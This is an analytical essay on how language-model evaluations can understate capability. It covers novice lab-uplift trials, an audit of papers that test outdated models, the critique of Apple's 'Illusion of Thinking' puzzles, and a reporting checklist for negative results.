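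Uplift depends on what the person asks, whether she can recognize a good answer, how skilled she is at the lab work, and how well she would have done without the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model given the chemists' page calibrates 50 percent of batches correctly. A student who has to prepare the samples herself might complete the assay 10 percent of the time with a textbook and 12 percent with the model, because she usually spoils the samples before there is anything to calibrate. The uplift of 2 points is little evidence of how well the model can calibrate. Conversely, a model that never completes an assay unaided might help her a great deal if it explains the one step that had stopped her.

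Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, with some support from their data. Benchmark questions are usually written in an expert's terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. In the group with models, 40 percent never uploaded an image, although the models could have commented on a photograph of the cells. Yet people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more use of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap.

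*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study without laboratory work, found a much larger benefit. Novices answered biology questions and wrote code on a computer, and access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy with models was about 3.4 times as high. The group with models did no better on one benchmark, which asks for long answers about virology. The comparison with the laboratory trial is loose because the tasks and participants differ, but it suggests that novices can get useful answers from a model without an expert's prompts, and that much of the difficulty in the laboratory lay in acting on those answers.

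Missing expertise may have mattered most in the DNA assembly task. The participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and reagents, and the models often suggested wrong ones. Hong and colleagues attribute this partly to the participants' difficulty in eliciting accurate answers, but we can't tell from the trial whether the models were also limited, because no expert questioned them about the same task. If a molecular biologist had got the right fragments from the models, they would have had an ability that the novices couldn't elicit. If she had also failed after a serious attempt, the models would more likely have lacked the ability.

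Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill with them will change. A future trial could add a third group that gets the models along with expert-written guidance. Comparing that group with the one given only the models would measure how much of the capability that experts can elicit reaches novices through the guidance.

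## How published studies turn one failed setup into a claim about AI

Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in the title of their paper, so readers know which generation of models the result applies to. Many academic tests of language models give readers much less information. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, with a bare prompt and no tools. Its abstract concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A newspaper could shorten this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads only the headline or the abstract would not learn which model failed or how the researchers set it up.

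### How far behind the tested models are

To find out how common this is, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an index of research papers, for work from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentions language models or names a popular one. *Frontier Lag*, their audit, starts from 112,303 records in its September 2026 revision. A language model screened the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law and coding, and reported a numerical result.

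They compare models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For each paper:

gap = score of the best public model at the time of the test − score of the best model in the paper

The gap can arise because the researchers used an old model, or a cheap one when the same developer already offered a better version. The index can't capture undisclosed settings, so Gringras and Salahshoor count those separately.

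The median gap across the 12,668 papers whose models have a score is 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grows by about 4 points a year, while the best models improved by about 12.5, so the models in papers are improving about two thirds as fast. In early 2026, the best model in a paper was still most often GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

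The figure for cheaper models is less informative. In 4,014 papers, the developer had a better model of about the same age, and the median shortfall was 12.63 points. But this group includes only papers with a shortfall, and most of them compare GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. Moving GPT-4's release date by one day lowers the median to 8.54.

Researchers also leave out important settings. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Of 524 full-text articles on such models, only 21.2 percent disclose whether reasoning was on, compared with 2.2 percent of abstracts. Only 5.6 percent of full-text articles on models that can use tools disclose whether the model had access to them, and about 1 percent disclose every setting that applies.

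### Conclusions about "AI" in general

An estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts (95 percent interval 47.3 to 57.9) draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general rather than about the models tested. A model labelled the abstracts, and the estimate corrects for its errors using 231 papers that two people also coded. Using only one coder's labels gives 50.2 percent, and using only the other's gives 58.6 percent. The odds of such a general conclusion rise by about 23 percent with each publication year.

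Many of these conclusions are positive, such as "AI shows promise in tutoring". Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the frontier, but they found no clear difference (−0.29 points, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.20). Using old models is still a bigger problem for negative conclusions, because newer models can probably do whatever an old one could, but an old model's failure is weak evidence that newer ones would fail.

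In 8.9 percent of papers in medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, the researchers tested a model that was at least 12 points behind, used a basic setup or left out a key setting, and drew a conclusion about AI in general without comparing the model with people. The share rises to 36.8 percent if either the general conclusion or the missing comparison is enough.

### Why the gap is smaller when papers give a date

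Among the 746 papers that give their evaluation date and have a scored model, the median gap is only 3.52 points. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assume the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. If researchers often test earlier than this, the comparison uses frontier models that didn't exist yet, and the gap looks too large. Assuming 365 days lowers the overall median to 3.83, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84.

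The 746 papers also tend to be older than the rest, because the dates come from papers with accessible full text, which are more often from 2023 and 2024. The median gap is 2.21 points for papers from 2024 and 14.01 for those from 2025 onward, so a group with more 2024 papers will have a smaller gap whatever the dating method. Applying the 180-day assumption to the same 746 papers would show how much of the difference comes from that assumption.

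The audit also increases the gap by assuming that a paper tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when it refers only to "ChatGPT". The full text of 189 such papers names the version, and the assumption made the gap too large in 119 of them and too small in none. Treating every unspecified "ChatGPT" as the best model then available in ChatGPT lowers the overall median gap to 2.21 points. The evidence is strong that the typical paper tests a model behind the frontier, but the gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 15 points.

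### What the audit leaves open

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any evaluation, so they can't say which negative findings would reverse with a newer model or a better setup. A finding from GPT-3.5 may still hold for the best models of 2026. They also recorded whether researchers described their prompts, but not whether the prompts were good. A paper could therefore test the best model available, disclose every setting and still underestimate the model because no specialist read the failures. The index gap compares different models, so it doesn't show how much better the same model would do with better elicitation.

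The audit also illustrates how shortfalls might combine. It starts with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified and applies nine downgrades, such as turning off reasoning, using a cheaper model and removing tools. Each downgrade leaves a fraction of the previous score, and multiplying the nine fractions gives about 0.12. The figure of 12 percent of frontier capability comes from this calculation and corresponds to a score of 9.9 percent.

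Multiplying the effects of downgrades is correct only if each downgrade lowers the score by the same proportion regardless of the others. Suppose that removing either the harness or the tools alone halves the score. Multiplying would give a quarter of the original score after removing both, but if the harness helps only by supplying the tools, half remains. Settings can also compensate for each other, as when a better harness made up for turning off GPT-6 Astra's reasoning on ARC-AGI-3.

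The fractions are also rough. Only three come from direct comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, and each of those also changes the model. The other six are estimates based on the nearest public tests. Gringras and Salahshoor present the figure as an illustration, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a measurement of how much academic studies underestimate AI.

### Apple's puzzles

A dispute over a June 2025 paper from Apple shows how a test can mix real failures with faults in its design. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player has three pegs and must move a stack of n disks from one to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small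 boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They had no tools and could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the team analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point the models began to reason less, although they had most of their token limit left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond certain levels of complexity, and newspapers reported the finding as a warning about AI reasoning.

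Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing and later corrected errors in the first version.) At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens, but one for 13 disks takes about 82,000, over the limit. In River Crossing, six or more pairs can't cross at all in a boat that holds three people, yet the grader counted every attempt as a failure. Lawsen also noted that in Blocks World, a block-stacking puzzle, the prompt asked for the shortest solution but the grader accepted any valid one. The models may therefore have worked on a harder problem than the one the grader checked.

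*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran ten trials of each version. The table combines its results with those in Apple's revision.

| Failure in Apple's tests | Fault in the test | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 13 or more disks | The answer exceeds the token limit | Apple removed these puzzles |
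| Hanoi, about 8 to 10 disks | None that explains the failures | Gemini still failed from about 8 disks |
| River Crossing, 6 or more pairs, boat for 3 | No solution exists | Apple removed these puzzles |
| River Crossing, 4 or 5 pairs, boat for 3 | None found | Gemini still struggled |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs, boat for 2 | None found | Gemini had little trouble |

The failures at eight disks are the most informative, because a full solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that failures begin well below the token limit, and suggests that models stop early because they predict a long answer. In one transcript, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40, and stopping early doesn't explain a wrong move. Gemini still failed when Dellibarda Varela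 and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, which removes the need for a long answer. Two copies of Gemini taking turns did even worse, and often moved disks back and forth without progress.

Some of the sudden drop could come from small errors adding up. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, about 73 percent of the time. It would solve the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, about 8 percent of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves in the ten-disk puzzle before its first mistake, but fewer than 50 in the 12-disk puzzle.

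Expert guidance would probably not have fixed these failures. Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the solution algorithms for the Hanoi and Checkers Jumping puzzles, and accuracy didn't improve on either. *LEAD* (2026), which studies the same two puzzles, attributes failures on long tasks more to errors in carrying out the steps than to an inability to plan. A written procedure can't help much if the model already knows it and makes mistakes while following it.

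A different answer format did help. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and in a small number of trials nearly all of the programs were correct. It was reasonable for Shojaee and colleagues to rule out tools, because they wanted to test reasoning. Programs for this puzzle are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. But the failures don't show that a model can't solve the puzzle for someone who lets it write and run code.

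Apple's results also depend on how much randomness the model uses when choosing tokens, a setting that many papers don't report. In Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1 failed from four blocks onward without randomness, but lasted until 30 with it. Shojaee and colleagues use this result to argue that randomness doesn't cause the failures, which seems right. But a paper reporting only the results without randomness would have put the model's limit at four blocks.

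The size of a River Crossing puzzle can be a misleading guide to its difficulty. Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which needs up to 200 crossings. An easy method is for two pairs to cross and one pair to row back, so that nobody is ever without their own agent. Taking five pairs across in a boat for three needs far fewer crossings but much more care, and this was the hardest version for Gemini.

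Later models still have trouble with other kinds of long tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 41.6 percent of the 77 long command-line jobs in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), and only GPT-6 Astra did better. These jobs involve tools and real software, so they don't show whether Astra could write out the moves for ten disks. Apple's study still shows that several reasoning models from 2025 made mistakes in long sequences of moves when they had to write them out without tools. That result is useful, but it doesn't establish a general limit on AI reasoning.

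### What a negative result should disclose

Critics could find the faults in Apple's tests because the paper reports the models, the token limit, the number of attempts and the full prompts. Many papers omit some of these details. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, in which nearly all gave the model version but only about half gave the exact prompt.

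They propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. The table compares its item titles with the information readers need to judge a failed test.

| What readers need | Matching items in VERSIO-AI |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and dates of the test | Items 1 to 3 |
| Settings, including reasoning, tools, harness and randomness | Items 7 to 10 and 12 |
| Prompts, in full | Item 11 covers the "prompting strategy" |
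| Budget, including tokens, attempts, money and experts' time | Items 8 and 12 cover reasoning effort and number of runs |
| Who reviewed the failures, and what they found | None |
| What the team tried, including changes that didn't help | None |

VERSIO-AI is strongest on the identity of the model and its settings. It also has items on the wording of claims, which require researchers to declare whether they mean to describe the best available models or a particular tier, and whether their conclusions fit the evidence. These items could prevent many unsupported claims about "AI" that a list covering only the test setup would miss.

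But a paper could satisfy the checklist and still have the faults in Apple's tests. None of the checklist's item titles mentions checking that the tasks were solvable or reading the failed attempts. The missing items are also the ones that matter most for expert guidance. If a paper reports its model, settings and prompt in full, readers can repeat the failure, but they can't tell whether a specialist tried to fix it.

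Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals reject without review any paper that omits the model version, the kind of capability it claims to measure or, where it applies, whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting all three takes about two sentences. They leave out the evaluation date, although their own median gap shrinks by two thirds among the papers that give one. A separate specification for the checklist does require the date, and they have not yet reconciled the two versions. Requiring it would be sensible, since reporting it takes almost no effort.

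In the assay example, the disclosure could fit in a short paragraph, with the prompts in an appendix. It would include the model version, dates, settings and held-out score. It would also include who read the failed transcripts, what the engineer repaired, how often the chemists revised their page and how many failures they could not explain. A reader could then judge whether another chemist or a newer model might do better.

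A team that can't afford two chemists can still publish a useful negative result if it states that no specialist reviewed the failures and that it tried only one prompt.
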